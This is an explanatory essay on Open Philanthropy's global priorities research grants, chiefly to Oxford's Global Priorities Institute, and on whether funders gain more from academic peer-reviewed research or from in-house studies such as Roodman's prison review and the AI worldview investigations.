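# Open Philanthropy's global priorities research grants and the choice between academic and in-house research

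## The grants, the institutes they paid for and how they ended

Global priorities research is the study of how to use limited resources to improve the world as much as possible. Philosophers and economists do most of it. They ask, for instance, whether a donor does more good by giving now or by investing and giving later, and whether a tiny chance of preventing human extinction can be worth more than almost certainly saving a few lives today. The field grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to help others as much as they can, using evidence and reasoning to work out how. Many of the field's researchers work on longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority.

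Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, began funding academic global priorities research in 2018. Most of its money came from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

A funder can get questions like these answered in three ways. It can pay a university institute, whose researchers choose their own problems within a broad agenda and publish in peer-reviewed journals. In peer review, independent specialists, usually anonymous, assess a manuscript and advise an editor on whether to publish it. The funder can also do in-house research, in which its own staff study the questions to inform its grants. Or it can support an independent research group, a nonprofit outside both the university and the funder. Open Philanthropy relied on Oxford for much of the philosophy. Its own staff worked mainly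 on AI, partly through a project called worldview investigations, in which they wrote up and tested the main beliefs behind the organisation's long-term giving. Whether it made sense to divide the work this way depends partly on what the university grants produced.

### The grants to Oxford

Most of the money went to the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at the University of Oxford, which opened in January 2018 with the philosopher Hilary Greaves as its founding director. Open Philanthropy gave £2 million to start it, and two private donors together pledged the same amount, according to *Global Priorities Institute*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to the institute, totaling about $17.6 million, and none after October 2023.

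| Date | Amount | Stated use | Open Philanthropy's reason or category |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | $3,112,969 | Fellows, operations staff, office, visitors, seminars | Supporting effective altruism |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | More early-career fellows | "Other areas" |
| June 2021 | $3,333,997 | General support | Growing the community that studies humanity's long-run future |
| August 2022 | $2,296,001 | General support | Global catastrophic risks |
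| February 2023 | $2,506,291 | Operational costs | Global catastrophic risks |
| October 2023 | $3,078,461 | Operational costs (two grants) | Global catastrophic risks |

The first figure includes a supplement from August 2019.

These amounts are a poor guide to GPI's budget in any one year because the grant periods overlapped. Open Philanthropy spread the 2018 grant over five years. The June 2021 grant covered four years, according to Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, and Open Philanthropy set the August 2022 grant to run for two. Exchange rates also affected the dollar amounts. The grants of June 2021 and October 2023 were almost equal in sterling (£2,391,333 and £2,395,000), but the later one was worth about $255,000 less in dollars. Over the institute's seven and a half years, grants from Open Philanthropy alone averaged about $2.3 million a year.

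The early grants paid mostly for people's time. In 2018 Open Philanthropy funded three early-career research fellows in philosophy or economics, two operations staff, a larger office, visiting researchers and seminars. In April 2020 it funded more fellows of the same kind. The institute reported in its *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* that four postdocs had joined in autumn 2020: Loren Fryxell and Benjamin Tereick in economics, and Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad in philosophy. Three more philosophers, Hayden Wilkinson, Adam Bales and Timothy Williamson, arrived between August 2021 and January 2022. None of the fellowships that Open Philanthropy described carried tenure, so they could last only as long as someone funded them.

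Open Philanthropy changed how it decided on funding after the first grant. Nick Beckstead, a member of its staff, investigated the 2018 proposal. He was also a philosopher who worked on the institute's own subjects, and GPI's publication list includes a paper on tiny probabilities and enormous values that he wrote with Teruji Thomas of GPI. For the 2020 grant, Open Philanthropy set the amount by combining the judgments of the members of its Committee for Effective Altruism Support. GPI staff reviewed the write-ups of both grants before publication, so the write-ups are agreed descriptions rather than independent assessments. For each later grant, Open Philanthropy published only a few sentences and gave no argument for the amount.

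The stated purpose of the grants also changed. Open Philanthropy classed the 2018 grant as support for effective altruism. By June 2021 the aim was to enlarge the community of people researching humanity's long-run future, and from August 2022 Open Philanthropy placed the institute under global catastrophic risks, its category for worldwide dangers such as pandemics and advanced AI. In 2023 it also began to describe GPI's work as "foundational cause prioritization research", meaning basic research on which problems deserve attention first. These changes may not have affected the research, since all six grants were titled "general support" and Open Philanthropy published no condition on what the philosophers should study. But GPI, which studied how to compare all possible ways of doing good, was now funded from the budget for one group of them, where it presumably had to look worthwhile beside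 grants aimed directly at AI or pandemics.

Open Philanthropy also changed how it sent the last two rounds of funding to Oxford. It sent the February 2023 money through Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, and split the October 2023 money between that charity and the university.

Other universities received far less than GPI for related work. In September 2022, Princeton got $27,555 for the philosophers Adam Elga and Calvin Baker to develop an undergraduate seminar on longtermism and existential risk, according to Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — Existential Risk Course Development*, a copy of the funder's database entry. Longterm Wiki's *University of Edinburgh — Effective Altruism Psychology Course*, a similar copy, lists $47,000 over two years from June 2022 for a course led by Matti Wilks on how psychology can help with the world's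 most pressing problems. Open Philanthropy also lists $134,198 for an economics PhD fellowship at Dartmouth, which it files under effective giving and careers. Together, the three grants come to a little over one percent of what GPI received.

### The Forethought Foundation and the fellowships

William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded both GPI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, started the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research in 2018 to extend the field beyond Oxford. It was part of the Centre, according to the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*, and worked closely with GPI. The plan was for GPI to bring researchers to Oxford while the Foundation supported academics wherever they already were.

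When MacAskill announced the Foundation in December 2018, he invited research defending or criticising longtermism, the idea that the very long-term effects of our actions should be our main concern. He also invited research on what longtermism would mean for decisions today, and on subjects important for the distant future, even if the work did not address longtermism itself.

MacAskill was trying to raise £1.5 million for 2019 and 2020 and had raised £450,000. The draft budget set aside £300,000 for staff and contractors, £170,000 for the office, travel and training, and between £650,000 and £1 million for programmes such as fellowships, small research grants and PhD scholarships. It excluded major research grants because the Foundation planned to recommend those directly to large donors. The Foundation had a team of four, including MacAskill, and part of their job was to help GPI by looking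 after visitors, saving staff time and advising on strategy.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the Foundation £278,488 (about $348,993) to promote academic research on global priorities, "especially across the long-run future". That is roughly a fiftieth of the GPI total, although the Foundation belonged to a larger charity and may have received Open Philanthropy money through other channels.

The Foundation's best-known programme was the Global Priorities Fellowship. Master's and PhD students in philosophy and economics received £5,000 for each year of the fellowship, came to an annual event in Oxford, and could apply to have their whole degree paid for. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) ran a separate Early Career Conference Programme. The two later merged into the Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship, for which the Foundation provided the £5,000 stipend and GPI provided four summer weeks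 of supervision in Oxford. Each fellow developed a research proposal with a supervisor and presented it at a closing workshop. Those who finished the project could return the following June to present the result, and GPI offered a prize for the best paper. Early-career postdocs could also take part, usually without the stipend.

GPI ran no fellowship in 2024 and planned the next one for June and July 2025. Its director by then was the economist Eva Vivalt, who had taken leave from the University of Toronto to succeed Greaves in 2023. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt had promised to give students and young researchers more attention, do more empirical economics, move into psychology and consider whether GPI had anything useful to add on AI. Skipping a year of the fellowship seems at odds with the first of these promises.

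Vivalt later explained that the programme took a great deal of researchers' time, all at one point in the year, which was hard to make up for. The best few participants also produced far more than the average one, so GPI could select more strictly, run the programme less often and keep most of the benefit. She argued that GPI would lose few good candidates, because a PhD takes many years (about six in economics) and a student who missed one round could join another. Saving money was a side benefit. The argument holds if a selection committee can tell in advance who the best few will be, but Vivalt offered no figures on that.

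### How the funding came into question, and how both bodies closed

Vivalt was answering an EA Forum reader's question about GPI's funding. GPI had published new research agendas on 29 November 2024, and the reader noticed that they covered more ground than the old ones while the budget seemed to be shrinking. The reader wrote that Open Philanthropy had made large grants about every six months between August 2022 and October 2023, but that none had appeared in the year since. The fellowship had not run, and the reader had the impression that postdoc hiring was on hold.

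Vivalt agreed that money was tighter than before and that this called for some different decisions at the margin, but she called the overall picture misleading. She said that Open Philanthropy was not GPI's only funder, and that GPI's funding had never been as concentrated as Open Philanthropy's website suggested. A grant could also pay for activities many years ahead, and the dates on the website did not match when GPI had applied for or received the money. The reader apologised and corrected the comment.

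The public record supports Vivalt's main points. Two private philanthropists had matched the seed grant in 2018, and a four-year grant from June 2021 would normally still have been paying out in late 2024, so a gap in new grants does not show that the institute was short of cash that winter. But Vivalt did not say how much the other funders gave or address the point about hiring, so outsiders cannot reconstruct GPI's finances from the exchange. The $17.6 million covers only what one funder disclosed, and the institute's full income was larger by an unknown amount. In the same reply, Vivalt said that she had resigned for personal reasons and that Adam Bales, one of the philosophers who had arrived in 2021, would be acting director.

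The Forethought Foundation was by then in its last year. MacAskill dates it from 2018 to 2024 on the *Nonprofits* page of his website. He went on to a different organisation with a similar name, Forethought Research, which studies how to handle rapid AI progress.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025 and gave no reason in its closing statement. Neither that statement nor Vivalt's reply of the previous winter supports attributing the closure to money, the change of director or relations with the university. When Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute shut in April 2024, it publicly blamed a fundraising and hiring freeze imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy, as 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* reported. GPI made no such complaint, so its closure should not be attributed to the same cause.

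GPI used the statement mainly to sum up its record. It had hosted 20 academic workshops and two series of memorial lectures, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson. Its summer fellowship had introduced many young researchers to the field. Its predoctoral programme in economics, for people who want research experience before a PhD, had placed alumni at Berkeley, Stanford, Northwestern, Chicago (two), Georgetown, Columbia, MIT, MIT Sloan, Oxford, LSE (two), the Toulouse School of Economics and Zurich. Fourteen placements at departments of that rank is a strong result for a small programme, though GPI didn't say how many people took part, and some of them would surely have done well without it.

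The long list of publications that comes with the statement is an imperfect guide to what the grants paid for. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) marked its staff with one symbol and its research affiliates with another, and included outsiders who had published in its working paper series. Staff wrote many of the philosophy papers in leading journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, but the economics papers in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review* came from affiliates such as Maya Eden, Antony Millner and Charles Jones. GPI also applied the staff symbol generously, including to an article that Vivalt published in 2020, three years before she became director. The philosophy papers are therefore much better evidence of the work GPI's salaries funded than the economics papers.

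Some of the work continues at LSE, which has set up a Global Priorities Research Group under Andreas Mogensen, who wrote more than a dozen of the philosophy papers on GPI's list. LSE's advertisement *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)*, which closed in November 2026, offered two four-year postdoctoral posts, ideally starting in September 2027, and did not name the funder. The researchers must spend at least half their time on the group's agenda, which they will help to write, and an ability to work on the risks and opportunities of transformative AI is "desirable but not essential". The group's first workshop is due on 16 and 17 December 2026. PhilEvents' *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research* lists Greaves among the speakers, along with Christian Tarsney, another philosopher from GPI's staff, who now works in Toronto.

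## The case for funding university research

In March 2017, eleven months before its first grant to GPI, Open Philanthropy published *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking*, a list of questions it could not answer to its own satisfaction. Luke Muehlhauser, a staff member, wrote it mainly for researchers and asked them to point out existing work or suggest ways to support more.

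Open Philanthropy was funding work on criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and reducing AI risk, and Muehlhauser called its way of comparing them "very intuitive and heuristic". GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had a more explicit method for global health, but that method relied on staff opinion. Each staff member said how they would weigh an extra year of healthy life against a higher income, or against preventing the death of a young child, and GiveWell used the median answer in its estimates.

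Muehlhauser also asked whether a donor should simply maximise expected value (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability) when the probabilities are little better than hunches. For example, he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more and did not know how to narrow that estimate much further. Other questions were how to divide money between worldviews and which animals deserve moral concern, as the farm animal grants made sense only if at least some animals deserve it.

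These problems are general, so a good answer to any of them would help other donors too. They also take a long time to solve. Universities pay people to spend years on a single proof or concept, but Open Philanthropy's staff had grants to make and could not easily do that.

### Two donors and one funding gap

One of the questions came from GiveWell, which called it the "giver's dilemma". In it, Alice and Bob both like a charity that can use another $X, and each is willing to give the whole amount. If Alice learns that Bob will give, she has a reason to spend her money elsewhere, since the charity will get its $X anyway. The same is true for Bob, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait for the other to give.

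Here is a made-up example of what can go wrong. Suppose Alice and Bob both value filling the gap at 10. A donor who waits instead gives $X to their own second choice, which they value at 6 and the other donor values at 2. If both give to the shared favourite, it receives twice what it can use, and the surplus achieves nothing. The table lists the value to Alice first, then to Bob.

| | Bob gives | Bob waits |
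|---|---|---|
| Alice gives | 10, 10 | 12, 16 |
| Alice waits | 16, 12 | 8, 8 |

Each donor does best by doing the opposite of the other. That leaves two stable outcomes, one where only Alice gives and one where only Bob does, and each prefers the one where the other pays. If neither knows the other's plans, the only symmetric equilibrium is for each to give with probability 0.4. Giving and waiting are then both worth 11.2, but the gap stays unfilled 36 percent of the time, and the charity gets double what it needs 16 percent of the time. If they split the bill and each gave the remaining half to a second choice, both would get 14, assuming that half the money does half the good.

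To agree on a fair split, the donors need to know how much each of them cares about the charity, but both have a reason to understate it. Economists study this kind of problem in mechanism design, the search for rules under which people do best by telling the truth. *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019) includes the donors' problem and names some of the tools. One is the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows, roughly, that no rule can guarantee efficient trade when buyer and seller each know only their own valuation. Greaves and colleagues asked whether the same obstacle arises when altruists with different moral views try to strike a deal. According to the economist S. Nageeb Ali, whom Muehlhauser cited, academics had done little or no work on coordination between philanthropists.

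Open Philanthropy faced a version of the dilemma in its grants. It usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding, and sometimes did so by matching all other donors combined. Muehlhauser worried that this encouraged some donors to hold back so that the funding gap looked bigger, and others to give early so that there was more for Open Philanthropy to match. GPI's seed money, half from Open Philanthropy and half from private donors, is consistent with this practice.

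An economist who knows the existing theorems has a large advantage in working on this dilemma over a grantmaker who doesn't. Open Philanthropy could have worked on it in-house, since GiveWell had already described three approaches and Open Philanthropy had tentative ideas of its own, but Muehlhauser had little confidence in those ideas.

### GPI's mission and Vivalt's network

GPI wanted to do more than answer a funder's questions. Greaves and colleagues observed that few people or institutions explicitly base their decisions on which option would do the most good, partly because nobody understands well enough how to tell. The effective altruism movement was an exception. Open Philanthropy alone had made more than 500 grants, worth over $500 million, since 2012. But many of the movement's ideas had not become mainstream in academia, which Greaves and colleagues blamed on "a lack of suitably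 rigorous foundational research". They believed other decision-makers would not widely adopt the approach until it had a broad base of good research and more interest from academics.

This argument combines a claim about quality with a claim about standing. The claim about quality is fairly safe, since Muehlhauser had said much the same about Open Philanthropy's own methods. Greaves and colleagues offered no evidence for the claim about standing, and the movement had already attracted much money and talent without academic approval. That claim may hold better for governments, whose officials often need a published source to cite.

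Open Philanthropy also had to let GPI choose its own subjects. The 2019 agenda made longtermism the institute's main focus for at least two years. It put animal welfare in an appendix of areas that GPI was not working on, for reasons of capacity and focus. By then Muehlhauser had already done much work on which beings deserve moral concern, and he had announced his own report on the question in 2017. A funder that needs a particular answer soon may have to produce it in-house, even if it has good university partners.

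Vivalt's case for universities depended less on what GPI's own staff wrote. As incoming director, she proposed a loose network of economists at other institutions, who would hear about research and funding opportunities and occasionally come to a workshop. By the winter of 2024–25, she expected GPI to make a difference mainly through outside researchers. She described economics and psychology at GPI as "stubs", with most of the work GPI supported happening elsewhere. She meant support through ideas, discussion and meetings more than through money.

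Her reasons had to do with how universities hire. A department usually wants a range of specialisms, so it has little reason to hire five professors who all study global priorities. A small institute in Oxford can't easily draw professors away from the institutions they have ties to. It can hire postdocs, but most people in the field aren't postdocs, and successful postdocs become faculty elsewhere. So if the field does well, most of its research must eventually happen outside the institute that started it.

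This seems to me the strongest advantage of university research, or at least the hardest for a funder to reproduce with its own staff.

A professor with a permanent post needs no salary from the funder and can keep working on the subject after an institute closes, which happened to GPI a few months later. But the network's effect on research is very hard to measure. A tenured economist might have written the same paper without going to a GPI workshop, and Vivalt did not say how many projects the network had started or changed.

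### Thorstad's argument from peer review

David Thorstad, a philosopher who joined GPI in 2020, made the most detailed case for academic standards. He later moved to Vanderbilt University, but GPI kept publishing his work, including *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He therefore had a stake in academic research, but he also knew Open Philanthropy's in-house research, because it had asked him to review one of its reports on AI.

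Thorstad set out the argument in June 2023. In peer review, authors don't learn who their reviewers are, so reviewers can be blunt without fear of retaliation. Many journals also hide the authors' names from the reviewers, and some hide them from the editors, so a famous name doesn't help. Reviewers can recommend rejection or ask for changes, and the paper may go through several rounds before the editor decides. Most readers cannot check a technical paper themselves, and this process lets them rely on people who can.

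Open Philanthropy commissioned outside reviews of some reports, but Thorstad thought these lacked the features that make peer review work. Authors tended to know who their reviewers were. Reviewers who wanted to stay on good terms with them, or with a foundation that paid well, had a reason to go easy, especially if the review would be published. Reviewers could rarely reject a report or insist on revisions. Open Philanthropy had in effect already decided to publish, and Thorstad had never heard of it scrapping a report after bad reviews. He added that most scholars ignore work that has not gone through a journal, so even a good report would not reach them.

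He relied partly on a survey by Mark Ware as evidence that peer review works. In it, 89 percent of researchers said review had improved their last published paper. That is encouraging, but the respondents had all succeeded under the system they were judging. He also cited two studies of whether reviewers can recognise good work.

Li and Agha examined more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared review panels' scores for the proposals with what the projects later produced, controlling for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, institution, career stage and degrees. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer publications, 19 percent fewer high-impact publications and 14 percent fewer follow-on patents. Because these differences remained after the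 controls, they suggest that the panels saw something in the proposals beyond the applicant's reputation.

David Card and Stefano DellaVigna (2020) studied papers submitted to four leading economics journals. Papers that referees recommended more strongly later received more citations. This study is closer to Thorstad's subject because the referees were judging finished manuscripts.

The NIH result is weaker than it looks for a funder choosing among good proposals. Fang and colleagues (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, examined the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percent, because NIH seldom funds anything below that. Within this group, the scores were poor predictors of which projects would be more productive. Panels can apparently tell strong proposals from mediocre ones, but not the best from the very good. Lindner and Nakamura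 (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, asked whether comparing scores with later publications is a proper test of the panels.

A bigger problem with using either study to defend peer review at GPI is that both measure success mainly by citations and publications. Academics both referee and cite papers, so a correlation between referees' judgments and citations could show only that members of a field share the same tastes, and perhaps the same mistakes. Medical research has an outside standard. Slides on the NIH study, hosted by COSSA (2015), a US association of social science organisations, mention healthy years of life saved as another possible measure. Nobody has an equivalent for a paper on population ethics. A funder also wants to know whether the paper should change its grants, which is a separate question.

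The two studies also didn't compare reviewed work with unreviewed work. They support Thorstad's claim that expert reviewers can sort academic research reasonably well. His further claim, that Open Philanthropy's reports would have been better if they had gone through journals, rests mostly on the survey and his account of the incentives.

### How Open Philanthropy's reviews worked in practice

The incentives did not always work as Thorstad feared, and his own review is the clearest example. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy had estimated in a report that there was a 5 percent chance of AI systems that seek power causing an existential catastrophe by 2070. In their reviews, Thorstad put the probability at 0.00002 percent and Nate Soares put it above 77 percent. Carlsmith published both reviews, along with ten others and his replies to some of them. Two reviewers were not publicly named, and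 an academic economist declined to have a review published. Open Philanthropy later paid for 21 forecasters with strong track records to assess the report.

The economists who read Davidson (2021), *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, were also frank. Tom Davidson, another member of staff, had argued that growth once rose from about 0.3 percent a year to 3 percent, so a further tenfold rise, to 30 percent, had some precedent. Benjamin Jones objected that the ratio depends on the starting rate. If early growth was 0.03 percent, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. Jones concluded that history shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that this made the argument less reliable, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3 percent.

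A good referee's report would contain much the same material, but journals usually keep those reports confidential. Here anyone can read both the objection and the answer, although no editor decides whether the answer is good enough. Thorstad returned to this in 2026, writing that some of Open Philanthropy's academic reviewers had been unenthusiastic and that their reviews had not always led to action.

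However, the power to reject may matter less for a funder than for a journal. A funder's report explains what its staff believe, and they may act on those beliefs even if the report is never published, so blocking publication would mainly hide their reasoning. It would be more useful to know how often a critical review changed an estimate or a grant, but Open Philanthropy's published reviews don't show this.

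### Paying for review without a journal

Journals are also slow, so some people have looked for ways to get expert criticism without them. The economist David Reinstein, who left British academia after 15 years, leads The Unjournal, a nonprofit that pays specialists to evaluate research publicly. It posts their reports and ratings with the authors' responses but, as *We are not a journal!* explains, does not publish the papers itself. Authors can still submit their work to a journal. Evaluators get at least $200, or $400 if they are experienced, and may stay anonymous.

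That deals with Thorstad's worry about retaliation, and The Unjournal also accepts some work that was never meant for a journal, such as think-tank reports. But its evaluators can't block publication, and it focuses on quantitative social science, so it would help little with most of GPI's philosophy.

In May 2026, the EA Forum post *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts and research proposals* suggested a simpler arrangement. Organisations would hire outside experts directly, preferably at the proposal stage, when mistakes are still easy to avoid. The post predicted better research and more credibility with people outside the movement.

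The post originally recommended a company that promised reviews within ten days, and the author believed that the academic publisher Wiley ran it. Clara Torres Latorre, a mathematician, pointed out that the company had no visible connection with Wiley and looked untrustworthy, and the author corrected the post. Torres Latorre liked the general idea but doubted the speed and the price. Journals usually give her 60 to 90 days for a review, and the whole process takes at least six months. Her last review had taken 10 to 15 hours, which she thought would be worth $300 to $500, about twice the figure under discussion.

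Another commenter expected such services to do a worse job than Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model. They also said that several effective altruist organisations had tried journals and been disappointed. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, which had reportedly spent a long time getting a paper into a good journal without improving it much or gaining much prestige. The commenter admitted that this recollection might be wrong.

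In AI safety, the argument is now about the whole field. In December 2025, Celia Ford argued in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that researchers had built a separate world of nonprofits, forums and funders to escape the slowness of academia, but had given up academia's checks and some of its credibility. (Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder, as the article discloses.) She reported that natural language processing researchers were frustrated with newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally), who they thought engaged too little with mainstream academic venues and so tended to reinvent existing methods.

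Ford also quoted a paper that compared research on scheming AI with the ape language studies of 50 years ago, in which enthusiastic researchers read too much into what they saw.

Ford also reported problems with conventional peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years anywhere else. Reviewing in computer science is unpaid and laborious, and some academics now use ChatGPT to do it, which one of the main conferences has condemned. Thorstad's description of reviewers as careful, anonymous specialists probably fits the philosophy and economics journals where GPI's researchers published better than machine learning.

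## The case for research outside universities

In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, argued that universities leave a whole class of useful research undone. He was speaking to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, in February 2018, the month of Open Philanthropy's first grant to GPI. He drew on the decade he had spent looking for research that would help donors decide where to give, after leaving a hedge fund in 2007 to co-found GiveWell.

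Karnofsky began by considering who wants research done. Companies and governments pay for what they need, and think tanks mostly write for governments. Intellectual work that nobody has commissioned falls to academics by default. Academics build their reputations by finding something new, and Karnofsky was glad that somebody does this. But a donor often needs someone to gather the existing studies, check whether they are reliable and explain what they imply for a decision. Hardly anyone does this, because no client demands it and academics gain little from work that isn't new.

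He had run into this at GiveWell. He had expected development economists to know whether bed nets, deworming pills or cash transfers help poor people most for the money, but learned that very few had tried to find out. An economist might publish one study of deworming, and then almost nobody would try to replicate it.

Wiblin objected that psychologists and nutrition researchers publish plenty of practical papers, such as studies of whether chocolate prevents cancer. Karnofsky answered that such work has low prestige, so it attracts little money and people often do it badly. Good critical reviews, in which someone works out which of a thousand studies deserve attention, are even rarer.

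### Roodman's review of prisons and crime

Karnofsky's main example came from Open Philanthropy's own staff. The organisation was funding campaigns to reduce the number of Americans in prison, and it wanted to know whether their success would raise crime. David Roodman, whom Karnofsky regarded as the gold standard of evidence reviewers, addressed the question in a long report, *The impacts of incarceration on crime* (2017). He examined about three dozen studies, all based on randomised experiments or on chance events in the justice system that resemble them, such as which judge a defendant is assigned. He obtained or reconstructed the data and code for eight of the studies and reran the analyses. He found significant problems in seven, and as a result he interpreted four of them very differently.

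Karnofsky told Wiblin that Roodman had found fatal flaws in about half of the best studies. That is true of the eight studies Roodman could rerun. The others may be better or worse, though Roodman came away trusting them less.

*Reasonable Doubt* (Roodman, 2017), a shorter account, splits the effect of prison on crime into three parts. Long sentences may deter people from committing crimes, prisoners cannot commit crimes outside while they are locked up, and prison may change how they behave after release.

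Roodman found almost no deterrence. One study of California's "three strikes" law, by Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok, implied that sentences 10 percent longer cut crime by 1 percent, and his reanalysis cast doubt on even that. Imprisonment did reduce crime while people were locked up. When California reduced imprisonment for less serious offences in 2011, each year of prison avoided led to about 6.7 more property crimes. But in four of the five studies that measured both this effect and crime after release, the increase in crime after release was at least as large as the earlier reduction. Roodman's best estimate was that imprisoning fewer Americans would have no net effect on crime outside prison.

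This was a convenient answer for a funder that was already paying for prison reform. Roodman recognised that he might be biased, or seem so, and he also worked out the strongest case against his own view. He estimated the benefit of one less year in prison at $92,000, mostly from savings to taxpayers and the value of freedom. On the pessimistic reading of the evidence, the added crime would cost between $22,000 and $92,000, so in the worst case reform roughly breaks even. He published his data and code so that others could check his work.

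By February 2018, a large number of journals had rejected Roodman's paper, beginning with the most prestigious. Karnofsky attributed the rejections to the paper's lack of a new method or new insight into criminals' minds, but he didn't quote any referees. The full report is also more than 130 pages long.

Economists took Roodman's work seriously. Marginal Revolution's *The Roodman Replication* (2017) called it "absolutely tremendous", and Tabarrok, whose three-strikes study Roodman had criticised, is one of the two economists who run that blog. Roodman also thanked 23 people for reading drafts, and most of them had written studies he was checking. Thorstad's worry about lenient reviewers hardly applies to those readers, since they had good reason to look for mistakes.

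### How far the argument goes

Karnofsky's picture of academia leaves out the textbooks and survey articles that academics write, and the journals devoted to mathematical exposition. Surveys tend to attract many citations, and leading mathematicians spend years turning decades of results into a book. However, academics usually do this work late in their careers. A doctoral student normally has to produce something original, and a new field may have no textbook for a long time. Academics also seldom write surveys for people who have to choose a policy or a grant, and reanalysing other people's data, as Roodman did, takes much longer than summarising it.

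Karnofsky thought the timing of transformative AI was a question of the same kind. He said a funder badly needs to know when it is likely to arrive, but estimating this doesn't require especially clever or groundbreaking work.

The comparison is weaker than he suggested. Roodman had three dozen studies to check. Anyone forecasting AI in 2018 had far less to go on and had to invent much of the method, which is closer to the original work that academics supposedly like. Both questions lacked a client, but that has changed for AI. Thirty-three countries, along with intergovernmental bodies, have taken part in the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of advanced AI. Forethought's *Donate* page lists the report among the projects its researchers have contributed to.

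### Worldview investigations

Open Philanthropy had another reason to study AI in-house. It was committing large amounts of money and many people's careers to the idea that this might be the most important century in history, because AI could set off an explosion in economic growth and scientific progress. Karnofsky recalled in 2021 that the reasoning had existed only in conversations, on whiteboards and in Google Docs, so he could not point critics to a single written account. He thought it unhealthy to bet so much on an argument that sceptics could not inspect.

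Open Philanthropy's remedy was to conduct worldview investigations, in which staff picked out the beliefs that mattered most to the argument and examined each one in a long, technical report, so that critics could challenge particular steps. The researchers included Joe Carlsmith, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, and outside specialists reviewed the drafts. The finished reports were dense, and it was hard to see how they fitted together, so Karnofsky connected them in a series of blog posts called *The Most Important Century*.

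Both this project and Roodman's review began after Open Philanthropy had started making the grants in question. Its staff were testing a view they already held, which is a weaker check than asking the question first. But a university institute could not easily have done this research for them, because the beliefs were Open Philanthropy's own and its staff were best placed to state them precisely.

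Open Philanthropy has since merged the team into a group that studies priorities among global catastrophic risks. Carlsmith went to Anthropic, the AI company, and Davidson co-founded Forethought Research, where he was still a senior research fellow in November 2026, according to Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026). Finnveden works with Forethought as an outside collaborator. In-house researchers have no tenure, and a funder can reorganise them whenever its needs change.

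### University rules and the end of FHI

Universities also have a practical disadvantage, because they make money hard to spend. In the summer of 2018, Nick Beckstead distributed about $1.44 million from two funds he managed for EA Funds, a service that pools individual donors' gifts. This was separate from his job at Open Philanthropy. He suggested that the five recipients use the money to save their staff time, for example by subsidising childcare or better electronics. He did not consider university groups because he believed their regulations made such spending difficult, according to EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018).

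GPI's head of operations agreed with him about Oxford. The institute could not pay for its employees' childcare directly, and it could not raise their salaries to cover the cost because the university had a standard pay scale.

A philosopher of science in the same online discussion was unconvinced. Grants can pay for someone else to do a researcher's teaching, as European Research Council grants often do, which saves the researcher a great deal of time. They can also buy equipment. The philosopher also suspected an unstated belief that people who share effective altruism's values do better research on its problems. The philosopher argued that choosing researchers for their values makes confirmation bias more likely, because people who share values tend to miss the same mistakes.

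Beckstead's reason was sound for childcare, but it doesn't justify the whole exclusion. He had told recipients that they could spend the money on something else if that seemed better, and a university group could have spent it on something else too. He wasn't avoiding academic research as such, since in the same round he gave the Centre for Effective Altruism $162,537 for a new project, which became the Forethought Foundation, to expand global priorities research in academia.

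The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had much more serious trouble with Oxford's rules. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it up in 2005 to study the largest risks and opportunities facing humanity, and Open Philanthropy became its biggest donor. In late 2020 the university stopped it from hiring. It froze fundraising as well, and every former employee who spoke to Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, believed that the aim was to throttle their work. (Open Philanthropy also funds Asterisk, the magazine that ran the article.)

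Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million in 2018, at the time the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history, but much of it remained unspent because the institute couldn't hire people. Getting one small grant into the institute's account had taken 308 emails, which staff jokingly adopted as a unit of work called "the Oxford".

The clearest loss to research came during the pandemic. Jan Kulveit had led a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI and wanted to extend it to the whole world, with warnings about a possible second wave. He was offered funding, but some of it would have gone to outside software engineers. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, so the expansion never happened.

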